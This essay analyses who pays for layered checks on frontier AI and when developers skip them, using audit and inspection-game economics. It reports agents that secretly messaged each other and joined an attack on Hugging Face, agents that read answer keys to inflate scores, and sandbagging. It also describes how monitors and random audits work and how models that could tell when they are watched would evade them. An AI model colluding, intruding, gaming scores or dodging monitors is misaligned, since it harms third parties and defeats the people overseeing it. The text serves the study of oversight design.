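# Who pays for layered AI verification, and when developers skip steps

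## The layers of checking and what they cost

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Their developers, the companies that build them and decide when to release them, put them through a series of checks before and during use. Each check is a layer, and whoever or whatever carries it out is a verifier, which can be a program, another AI model, an employee, an outside assessor or an official. A typical series starts with automated tests and ends with a decision to release the system or put it to work. The checks in between are intermediate layers.

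Developers use several layers of checking because any single layer misses some faults. If one test misses one dangerous model in ten, and a second test also misses one in ten for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a hundred. (The reasons are often related when AI models do the checking, since they tend to share errors.) The extra layers protect anyone a faulty system could hurt, and most of those people have no dealings with the developer. Someone, usually the developer, has to pay for each layer and may get little back for the money. Whether the payer decides a layer is worth it depends on what the layers do and what they cost.

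Much of the public information on cost comes from one episode. In July 2026, OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on their own, and OpenAI intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises.

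### The layers in order

An automated evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and scores the results by a set rule. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) puts these tests first, before monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer pays, and each test is cheap because no person has to read the answers, which is also the tests' weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI agents that improved their own instructions for work such as contract review. In one case the agents scored 100 percent by reading answer keys left in their environment, when their true rate was 68 percent.

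ExploitGym had a different flaw. The paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route, and METR found that agents stuck with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat. Removing those tasks would have taken expert time at the first layer, but leaving them in contributed to an incident that cost much more at the later layers.

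The next layer is AI monitors, which check the record of a model's work (its actions, its written reasoning and sometimes its internal activity) and produce alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitors work after the July incident. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and check the full sequence of activity for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system also pages staff. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts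 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI treats the cost as part of internal research and will not pass it on to customers.

In internal review, people assess alerts, test scores and proposed safeguards. They may dismiss an alert as a false alarm, call for a pause, or recommend what protection the system needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from its own leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject the advice. The developer pays the reviewers' salaries, and the reviewers answer to the people whose plans they may delay.

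Outside assessors see what the developer lets them see, which can include transcripts, test access to models and conversations with staff. They then write a report, which the developer usually has a chance to redact. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from four organisations inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Funding for this layer varies. METR accepts free use of the models but takes no payment from OpenAI for such assessments, so it must cover its researchers' time from other funds. For the July incident, OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

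The last layer is review by a board or a government. Reviewers mostly read what earlier verifiers have written, then issue a decision or an order, or open a further investigation. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees management's decisions on safeguards, at the company's expense. In the European Union, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can issue an alert that triggers the European Commission's powers to investigate, and the public pays. California's legislature has passed a bill under which the state would certify private organisations to test frontier models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the California scheme settles who pays for the computing power an investigation uses.

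In practice, developers run the series of checks more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's protections by stage: isolation of models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and defences against misuse once the model is public. The developer pays for a layer such as monitoring for as long as the model runs, and could stop at any time.

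### Money and staff, computing power, delay

Layers of checking have three kinds of cost: money, mostly for staff; computing power, which the developer could otherwise use to train models or serve customers; and delay cost, which is what the developer loses when a layer delays a release. The mix differs from layer to layer. An automated evaluation uses computing power and hardly any staff time, while a board meeting uses no computing power but can hold up a release for weeks.

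In the METR and Redwood inquiry, an outside assessment, the researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free. The researchers used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI raised their speed limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, or about $22,000 per day on the premises for each of the three researchers.

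The researchers could not fully trust the analysis that money paid for. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but one agent missed a large amount of data and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR warns that other errors probably remain, and that the researchers could not rule out deliberate deception by a model that had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Still, the team judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

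OpenAI and the researchers planned for two days on site at the end of July, but the work took six days over three visits. During the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. Only for the third visit, in mid-August, did the company supply nearly 1,200 more, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. If they had kept to the plan, the public account of the incident would rest on less than a quarter of those transcripts. Outside assessment is an easy layer to cut back because even a short, cheap version ends in a published report.

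OpenAI's search through its own records has cost far more than the METR and Redwood inquiry. OpenAI says it must review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. One day of the review costs more than the outside inquiry's entire credit bill, and a month would cost about $15 million. Much of the expense comes from checking the records late. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run or use of a model with tools.

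In a statement of 18 August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring work as it happens at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters in training. The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI spends 20 percent of compute watching its own systems, which is a much larger claim. Monitoring would add about 2 percent to the company's total computing if the monitored work made up a tenth of it, and 10 percent if it made up half. OpenAI did not say which is closer. It said the overhead varies substantially from one kind of work to another, so the 20 percent is an average over very different cases.

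The figure would be higher without the staged design. Suppose a simple check costs one cent per transcript and a thorough one costs a dollar. Thorough checks on a million transcripts cost $1 million. If the simple check runs first and sends only the most suspicious 2 percent to the thorough one, the total falls to $30,000. However, anything the simple check misses never reaches the thorough one. Wahi uses the same ordering on a small scale. It applies mechanical rules to each proposed change before an AI grader evaluates it, so the grader doesn't have to process obvious failures. A change that fails the rules goes back for revision, and after three failed attempts the system drops the change and restores the last working version.

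Checks that save computing power can require more staff time. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several leading models look for misbehaviour in agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80 percent of sandbagging, which is the hiding of abilities. But misbehaviour may be rare, in which case most alarms would be false. If 1,000 of a million transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would find about 800 of them and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms. Reviewing all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating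 how common misbehaviour is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

The people who could do the sorting are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. He also told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If he is right, an outside assessment also takes up the time of the developer's staff. The METR and Redwood team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, during what the team called an unusually busy period.

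Delay is the hardest of the three to price. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many tests of Astra, its next model, were waiting for more secure computing environments. The company cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure for either. If a hypothetical new model would bring in $50 million a week, a two-week delay would affect $100 million of sales, or 250 times the credits that METR and Redwood used. Most of those sales may come two weeks later, but they are lost if customers go to a rival in the meantime, so the cost of a delay depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

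These figures are incomplete. The $400,000 covers only credits, not the researchers' pay, the weeks of writing between and after the visits, or the hours OpenAI's staff spent assembling data. It is also presumably a retail value, and running the models probably cost OpenAI less. The figures also exclude Hugging Face's expenses in dealing with the intrusion. They all come from one developer in the months after a serious incident, so they are a poor guide to the price of a routine check in a quiet year. Judging whether a layer is worth its cost would also require knowing how much harm it prevents, and there is no comparable figure for that.

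### Why human checking gets relatively dearer

Some of these costs should fall as computers improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of which ones will and which won't. The authors, three economists, give every task two costs. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of having an AI agent do the task is

cost to automate = H ÷ (K × (A + P))

H stands for how complex the task is, or more exactly how many things one would have to measure to do it well. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data that a firm holds. Ten times as much computing power makes the task ten times cheaper to automate. The cost of having a person check the result is

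cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

Here S is the checker's accumulated experience, w is the pay for that experience, and t is the time until the truth about the result is known. That time is a few milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, and years for an investment in a new company. The formula multiplies pay by the whole waiting time, even though nobody works through all of it, because the checker remains answerable for the result throughout.

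The second formula does not include computing power. Suppose a task costs $100 to automate and $100 to check. After a tenfold increase in computing power, it costs $10 to automate and still $100 to check. Hiring better experts may not lower the cost of checking either. Someone with twice the experience needs half the time, but if their pay is more than double, the check costs more. The supply of experts also grows slowly, because people gain experience by doing the kind of routine work that agents are taking over.

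Catalini and colleagues then add two thresholds. Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a human worker, and they check the result when the check costs less than a budget B, the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that pass both tests are safe to hand to agents. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what they call the Runaway Risk Zone. They measure the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This understates the problem somewhat, because the second share includes tasks that people can check but agents can't yet do. Those tasks offset risky ones in the subtraction, so the gap can be zero while the risky zone is large.

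The gap encourages unverified use because a firm can usually use an agent's output without checking it. The output is useful, or looks useful, as soon as it exists, while checking it may cost more than the firm hoped to earn from the task. As computing power grows, more tasks cross the first threshold, but nothing in the formulas moves the second threshold to match.

In the paper's scheme, a check that a machine can run against a fixed measure, such as a software test, counts as automated work and gets cheaper as other automated work does. This covers automated evaluations and most monitoring. Internal review, outside assessment and board decisions rely on judgement, which suggests that the intermediate layers staffed by people will look more and more expensive beside the automated ones. The METR and Redwood inquiry fits this pattern only partly. Machines did most of the reading, at a price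 that should fall, but there was too little human time to confirm what they had found. The paper acknowledges that better tools for inspecting agents could shorten the wait for the truth, and so make human checking cheaper. Its formulas rest on assumptions about how costs behave, not on measured costs, and its claim that the gap between the costs of automated work and human checking must widen depends on such tools improving more slowly than the agents do.

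### Who bears the harm

The budget B is the most that someone will pay, so it depends on who is paying. A developer deciding on a check will normally count its private loss, which is the part of the harm that falls on the developer itself through repairs, fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The social loss is the whole harm to everyone, including the developer. When the social loss is much larger than the private loss, a developer can refuse a check that is well worth its price to the public.

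In a hypothetical example, an agent does a task worth $50 and costs $5 to run. An expert check costs $60 and catches every error. One unchecked run in a hundred goes wrong and does $10,000 of damage, an average of $100 a run. Society therefore loses $15 a run with the check and $55 without it, so it would be better not to do the task at all. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, its average loss from errors is $10 a run, and it earns $35 a run by skipping the check.

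Cheaper checking does not by itself solve this. If the price of a check drops to $20, a checked run yields $25 and the task becomes worth doing for everyone, but the developer still prefers an unchecked run, which yields it $35. It will pay for the check voluntarily only once the price falls below $10, its own share of the damage. Catalini and colleagues describe the same split across the whole economy, where firms keep the gains from unverified agents while the risk spreads to everyone else. They recommend liability rules that would move more of the loss back to the firms.

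The July incident divided the harm roughly this way, though OpenAI's share was substantial. Hugging Face had intruders on its servers, and a customer of the cloud company Modal lost control of a computing environment it had rented. OpenAI has paid for the review of its records, the added monitoring and the halted training, and much of that spending came because the attack became known. Other intrusions took longer to surface. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government website in June 2026 and reached unpublished data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this only on 29 September, and until then it had borne none of the cost.

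## When it pays to check, and why promises to check are hard to keep

No verifier can afford to check everything, so each has to decide which reports to check. Economists study this choice in models of costly state verification, in which one party knows the facts (the "state") and another can learn them only by paying for a check. The early models covered loans, insurance and taxes. They fit AI imperfectly, but they show which checks are worth their cost and why a verifier who has promised to check will often be tempted not to.

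### Checking only some reports

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why firms often borrow by promising a fixed sum, when a payment that varied with their profits would spread the risk better. In his model, a borrower needs money for a project with an uncertain income. Both sides know the odds in advance, but only the borrower sees how the project turns out. The lender can find out through a costly check that is always accurate. Before the project starts, they agree which incomes will lead to a check and how much the borrower will pay in each case.

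Borrowers who aren't checked must all pay the same sum, whatever their income. If a contract required 30 from a borrower who earned 60 and 40 from one who earned 80, with no check on either, the borrower who earned 80 would claim to have earned 60 and keep the extra 10. Borrowers must also have a reason to accept a check when the contract requires one, so the payment after a check plus the cost of the check must be less than the sum they would pay without one.

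Townsend then proves, under some assumptions about risk and the cost of checks, that with the best contract the lender checks every income below a cut-off and none above it. A borrower who did well can pay the fixed sum, so the lender doesn't need to know exactly how much they earned. Only a borrower who did badly needs to pay less, and the check stops everyone else from claiming the same relief. Ordinary debt works roughly this way. The lender takes a fixed repayment and examines the borrower's books only if the borrower defaults.

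For example, suppose a project's income is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the borrower owes 40, and a check costs 5. If the lender checks only reports below 40, it checks 40 percent of the time, at an average cost of 2. Checking every report would cost 5. The lender collects 32 on average: 24 from borrowers who pay in full and 8 from those who default and hand over what they have. A contract that gave the lender 64 percent of all income would also bring in 32, but the lender would have to check every report.

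The lender also keeps the cost of checking down by taking everything in a default. If it took only half, the fixed sum would have to rise to about 53 to bring in the same 32. More borrowers would then default, and the average cost of checking would rise to 2.67. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, explains that simple debt is the best contract when neither side minds risk and chance doesn't decide who gets checked, because it needs the fewest checks. Townsend's borrower does mind risk, and in his version with a fixed checking cost, the lender leaves the borrower a little after each check.

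A similar rule applies to AI. A report is worth checking when the person making it gains by being believed. A borrower gains by claiming low income, and a developer gains by claiming low danger, because that brings a quicker release and lighter safeguards. A developer that admits its model is dangerous has little reason to be lying. But most developers will report that their models are safe enough to release. If developers claim this in 95 of every 100 reports, checking only those saves 5 percent of the cost of checking them all. To save more, the verifier has to leave some of those 95 unchecked too.

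### Leaving it to chance

Townsend saw that random checks could do better than his debt contract. A borrower caught falsely claiming a low income may lose everything, so the lender can keep borrowers honest without checking every claim of low income. He noted that bank examiners, tax authorities and large companies already used some randomness, and he accepted that this limited the force of his main result. Villamil calls Mookherjee and Png's version of this objection well known.

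The audit probability is the chance that a given report gets a check. To find how high it has to be, suppose that a lie gains 10 if nobody checks it, and that a liar who is caught gets nothing and pays a penalty of 40. At an audit probability of 20 percent, the liar has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10, worth 8 on average, and a 20 percent chance of losing 40, which also comes to 8. Lying no longer pays. In general,

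audit probability needed = gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If each check costs 5, honesty now costs the verifier 1 per report on average, where checking everything would cost 5.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the best scheme for an auditor who can choose the payments as well as the audit probabilities. Under this scheme, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited. The auditor should also give some money back after an audit, which their earlier working paper, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (1985), describes as a rebate for telling the truth. Like a penalty, the rebate discourages lying because it widens the gap between what an audited liar and an audited honest person end up with. In the example, a rebate of 10 would cut the necessary audit probability from one in five to one in six.

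Bigger penalties reduce the need for checks further. Townsend observed that with a severe enough penalty, the audit probability could be made arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, a penalty can't exceed what the liar has to lose. Suppose a borrower earned exactly 40, owes 40, and claims to have earned nothing. If nobody checks, the borrower keeps the 40. If the lender checks, it takes the 40 it was owed, and nothing is left to take as a penalty. Only a check that is certain to happen would deter this borrower.

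### The commitment problem

So far we have assumed that the verifier does whatever the contract says. Suppose the 20 percent audit probability deters lying, so everyone reports honestly. From then on, every check costs 5 and finds nothing. This creates a commitment problem: the verifier would save money by quietly skipping the checks, but if people expect it to do so, they will start to lie.

In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) studied a principal who hires an agent without knowing the agent's production costs and can't make a binding promise to audit. The contract then has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Even under the best contract available, some agents break the rules. The lack of commitment leads to both more auditing and more cheating than there would be with a binding promise.

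In *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, Krasa and Villamil (2000) let the lender decide whether to go to court after seeing how much the borrower has paid. The borrower can then offer a little more if the lender agrees not to go, which would save them both the cost of court. Random checks are best if the parties can bind themselves in advance, but Krasa and Villamil show that simple debt is best if they can't, even though the contract could use random checks. Villamil explains that a fixed repayment reveals very little about the borrower's income, so the two sides have little new information to renegotiate over.

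The result also requires that enforcement bring in more than it costs on average, a condition that matters more for AI. In the loan example, honest defaulters have 20 on average, so a check that costs 5 collects 20 even if nobody has lied, and the lender will want to check regardless of what it promised. A safety check on an honest report usually only confirms the report. Automated evaluations are a partial exception, since a developer wants the scores anyway to see whether its model has improved. Layers without such a by-product depend more on someone keeping a promise to check.

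### Why a bigger penalty may not reduce lying

Without commitment, the situation is an inspection game. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) defines this as a game in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. In its only equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies, both players choose partly at random.

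With the same numbers for the liar, suppose the auditor gains 25 from catching a lie and spends 5 on each check. If a share q of reports are false, a check brings in 25 × q on average, which covers the 5 spent only when q is at least 20 percent. When q is lower, the auditor stops checking and people lie more, and when it is higher, the auditor checks everything and people stop lying. The only equilibrium is where 20 percent of reports are false and the auditor checks 20 percent of all reports.

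If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, lying is no longer worthwhile at the old audit probability, so people stop. Checks are then no longer worthwhile either, so the auditor cuts them back until lying breaks even again, at an audit probability of 10 percent. The share of false reports returns to 20 percent, because that is still the only share at which the auditor is willing to check some reports and skip others. That share depends only on the auditor's figures, the 25 and the 5. The penalty affects only the liar's calculation, which determines how often the auditor checks.

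| | Audit probability | False reports | False reports nobody checks, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Penalty raised from 40 to 90 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Cost of a check halved to 2.5 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Auditor's gain from a catch doubled to 50 | 20% | 10% | 8% |

So the higher penalty saves the auditor money, but slightly more lies go undetected. The political scientist George Tsebelis popularized this result in 1989, and people have disputed it since.

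One objection is that the two sides' payoffs are often connected. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* raises it for tax evasion, where the model's assumption of independent payoffs is hard to defend. If an authority keeps the fines it collects, a higher fine also raises what it gains by catching someone, so lying falls, as in the last row of the table. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings mainly from UK studies and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law.

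*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) challenges the result in a different way. It simulates a limited number of people whose behaviour evolves over time, and finds that high penalties do suppress crime. In a small simulated population, the number of offenders can fall to zero by chance, and it then stays there. I wouldn't expect skipping to die out for good in this way among frontier developers, even though there are few of them, because a developer can think of a shortcut that none of its rivals is using.

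The paradox disappears when the auditor can commit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an authority that announces its audit probabilities in advance and sticks to them, as a benefits agency might when it verifies applicants' savings. The paper proves that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can then only help the authority, even if applicants settle on the pattern of lying that is worst for it. In the running example, an auditor committed to checking each report with a probability just above 20 percent would face no lies, at a cost of about 1 per report. With the penalty at 90, the cost would fall to about 0.5.

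However, commitment doesn't help if the auditor has the wrong goal. Andreozzi lets the inspector move first and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The numbers here show one way this can happen. If an auditor that cares only about its 25 per catch commits to checking slightly more than 20 percent of reports, nobody lies and it loses 1 per report, but if it commits to slightly less, everybody lies and it earns nearly 4. Paying a verifier by the catch can therefore give it a reason to keep misconduct going.

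Tax data make it possible to estimate the loss when an authority has not committed to an audit policy. Di Porto and co-authors did this by fitting a model of strategic auditing to Italian audit records, then comparing decentralised enforcement with a hypothetical policy to which the authority had committed. Nobody could do the same for frontier AI yet, because there are too few developers and audits.

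### Training an AI model against an AI auditor

The inspection game has already had a trial inside AI training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, set up a game between two AI models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send an answer for a closer check. Training favours whatever earns reward, and the solver gets some benefit from an answer that is persuasive but wrong. In slightly simplified notation, the equilibrium is

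share of honest answers = (C − k) ÷ (C + F)

audit probability = G ÷ L

C is the auditor's reward for a catch, k is what it loses by running an audit, and F is what it loses by a false alarm. G is the solver's gain from a bad answer, and L is the difference between its reward after a good verdict and after a bad one. With C at 25, k at 5 and F at 0, the share of honest answers is 80 percent, as before. With G at 10 and L at 50 (the lost gain of 10 plus the penalty of 40), the audit probability is 20 percent, also as before. If the auditor loses 5 for each false alarm, honest answers fall to 67 percent, because checking is then worthwhile only if the solver lies more often.

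The equilibrium is also unstable. During training, the models gradually change their behaviour in response to each other, and these changes don't generally move them towards the equilibrium. So Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards to try to keep the pair near the best outcome, where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely needs to act.

They tried this on programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and writes one test that should fail if the code has a bug, or declines. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, a controller picked one of eight reward schemes, and the solver and then the auditor trained under it for 75 steps each. The controller then scored the pair on fresh problems. Correct programs scored highest, and bugs that the auditor missed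 scored lowest. Over time, the controller more often picked schemes that had scored well recently, while still trying those it had less data on.

By the end, the solver submitted wrong programs in 28.6 percent of all attempts at the test problems, including attempts where it declined to submit one in the total. The best comparison method ended at 59.8 percent, so the new method cut these coding "hallucinations" by 52 percent. On a separate set of 400 problems, the new method's rate was 56.8 percent, compared with 84 percent for a method with simple fixed rewards.

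Much of the reduction came from the solver declining to answer. On the separate set it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward version, and by the researchers' own scoring it did worse than the untrained model. But its refusals were fairly well targeted. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86 percent of the test problems it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all the test problems. They trained each method only once, so luck may account for some of the difference. The controller's final estimates for the eight schemes were also nearly identical, which makes it hard to say what produced the gain.

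One comparison run, which kept a reasonable-looking reward scheme fixed throughout, is more relevant to the commitment problem. Midway through training, its auditor was declining to flag anything 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that correct programs had become common enough to remove the reward for checking. This is the predicted collapse, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed. About 60 percent of the solver's outputs on test problems were still wrong at the end of the run, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. The scheme also took 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test and gave it only 1 for a catch, so flagging nothing may have been safer for a small model that often writes bad tests.

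### Developers checking their models

A developer checking its own model is in some ways the easier case. The developer can write the audit probability into software, which will keep checking 20 percent of runs however long it finds nothing. The penalty is a change to the model in training, so bankruptcy doesn't limit it. But the commitment problem returns when the developer sets its budget. After a year in which monitoring finds little, somebody at OpenAI is likely to ask whether its 20 percent overhead for monitoring could be 10 percent. If there are several layers, the later ones are more likely to face that question, because the earlier ones leave them less to find.

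Rewards are also an imprecise way to shape a model's behaviour. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver on its own and gave it a tenth of a point for declining, it declined 97.5 percent of the time. Random checks work only if the model can't tell which runs will be checked, because otherwise it has no reason to behave well on the others.

Real checks also make mistakes, which Townsend's model rules out. Agarwal and colleagues extend their formula to cover this:

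audit probability = G ÷ ((1 − 2e) × (d − f) × L)

Here d is the share of bad answers that a check detects, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The error rate e is the chance that an answer is the opposite of what the solver intended, for example because of an honest mistake. At the rates Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging (d = 80 percent, f = 5 percent), the audit probability has to rise from 20 percent to 27 percent. If the solver also has an error rate of 10 percent, the audit probability has to rise to 33 percent.

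False alarms can, perversely, keep an auditor checking honest answers if it earns a reward each time it flags an answer as bad, even by mistake. With a 5 percent false alarm rate and a cost of 5 per check, a reward above 100 would be enough. Everyone would then be honest and the auditor would check everything, which solves the commitment problem but makes the total cost of checking as high as possible.

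Agarwal and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement that they have not yet tested. A judge, who might be a person, would review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. If the sample contains a bad answer, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor can't gain by leaving bad answers unflagged. Someone still has to keep paying for the sample reviews, even when they turn up no bad answers.

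### Regulators checking developers

A regulator faces a harder version of each problem, starting with the penalty. In the formula above, L is the most a developer can lose by getting caught. With the same imperfect checks, a firm that gains 10 from a false report and can pay a penalty of only 10 has an L of 20, and the regulator must audit with a probability of 83 percent to deter it. If the firm can pay only 5, the formula gives 111 percent, so even checking every report would not deter it. A large developer can pay large fines, but the harm from a dangerous model could exceed the value of any company. A start-up close to running out of money has little to lose.

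*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) works out the best policy for an auditor that must check everyone at the same rate, even though some parties have more to lose than others. Any given rate deters those who would lose most and leaves the rest undeterred. Deterring the last few can cost more than it is worth, and the paper proves that full deterrence is the best policy only as the cost of an audit approaches zero. Some cheating can therefore remain even under a well-run audit system. That is reasonable for parking fines but less reassuring for frontier AI, where the firms with the least to lose may also have the weakest safeguards, and one of them could do a great deal of harm.

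The models also assume that the party making the report knows the truth, but developers often don't. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion into the New South Wales website for months, and a report denying any intrusion during that time would have been wrong without being a lie. Penalties for lying can make this worse. A developer that tests thoroughly and finds a fault has to admit it or risk the penalty, while one that skips the test can say in good faith that it knows of no fault. A penalty aimed only at lies therefore gives developers a reason to drop the intermediate layers that would reveal faults.

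A regulator also needs a reason to check. In the inspection game, raising the maximum fine doesn't change the rate of lying unless it also changes what the regulator gains from a check or what the check costs. The regulator's independence matters too. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* that an auditor who can't commit and is easy to corrupt may be useless, however stiff the sanctions for fraud. Like any verifier that hasn't made a binding promise to check, a regulator will find checks easiest to justify just after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's spending on checks followed that pattern after the July attack.

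It may be hard even to tell whether a regulator is keeping its promise to audit. A tax authority that promises to audit 20 percent of returns handles so many that anyone with the totals can see if it has stopped. Suppose a regulator makes the same promise about frontier models and receives five reports a year. Even if it gives each report an independent 20 percent chance of being audited, there is a 33 percent chance that it will audit none of them, so developers could learn very little from a year without audits about whether the promise still held.

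## Which layer a developer cuts first

Whether a layer is worth keeping depends on how it fits with the developer's other layers. Some layers back each other up, so a dangerous fault gets through only if all of them miss it. Others form a chain in which each layer depends on the one before it, so a single failure can ruin the whole series.

### Layers that back each other up

Suppose that any one of a developer's layers can stop the release of a dangerous model. A layer then makes a difference only when the model has a defect, every other layer misses it, and this layer catches it. So

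value of a layer = D × M × C × L

D is the chance of a defect, M is the share of defects that all the other layers miss, C is the share of those missed defects that this layer catches, and L is the loss if a defective model is released.

If a model has a 2 percent chance of a defect that would do $1 billion of damage, the average loss with no checks is $20 million. Suppose the developer has three layers, which catch 70, 60 and 80 percent of defects and miss the rest for unrelated reasons. On its own, the middle layer would be worth 2% × 60% × $1 billion, or $12 million. But the other two layers together miss only 6 percent of defects (30 percent of 20 percent), so adding the middle layer to them is worth 2% × 6% × 60% × $1 billion, or $720,000.

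If the middle layer costs $150,000, society should want to keep it, but a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss values it at $72,000 and will drop it. Dropping it leaves the developer $78,000 better off and society as a whole $570,000 worse off. Because the developer's gain is small, a modest fine or subsidy would be enough to make it keep the layer.

Cutting one layer can make another worth keeping. While all three layers are in place, the first also costs more than it is worth to the developer, $150,000 against $112,000. Once the middle layer is cut, the first catches more, so its value to the developer rises to $280,000 and the developer keeps it. If every layer costs $150,000, a developer keeps all three if it bears more than about 21 percent of the loss, two if it bears between 5.4 and 21 percent, one if it bears between 0.9 and 5.4 percent, and none below that.

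Budget reviews can easily get this wrong. The three layers together prevent $19.5 million of average losses, but the values of the individual layers, each measured beside the other two, add up to only $3.8 million. Counting how many defects each layer catches is no better:

| Layer, in order | Catch rate | Catches per 100 defects | Catches the other layers would have missed | Value beside the others |
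|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70 | 5.6 | $1.12 million |
| Second | 60% | 18 | 3.6 | $720,000 |
| Third | 80% | 9.6 | 9.6 | $1.92 million |

A developer that cut whichever layer caught the fewest defects would start with the third, which is the most valuable. No layer comes after it, so the defects it catches would otherwise get through verification. The first layer catches the most because it runs first, but the later layers would have found most of those defects anyway.

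The developer would also wait a long time for the data. At ten models a year, the third layer would catch a defect about once every 52 years. Even a working layer would usually go a decade without a catch, so the developer couldn't tell from such a decade whether the layer was useless.

If the layers all cost the same, the developer first cuts the one with the lowest catch rate, wherever it sits in the series. But prices differ, and the best layer may be the most expensive. Suppose the three layers cost $100,000, $50,000 and $200,000. The developer then keeps the weak middle layer, which is worth $72,000 to it, and drops the strong third one, which is worth $192,000. Dropping the third layer saves the developer a net $8,000 but adds $1.92 million to the average social loss. Layers staffed by people are the most likely to be dropped despite a high catch rate, especially since these prices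 leave out the delay cost.

### Inspection rules from factories

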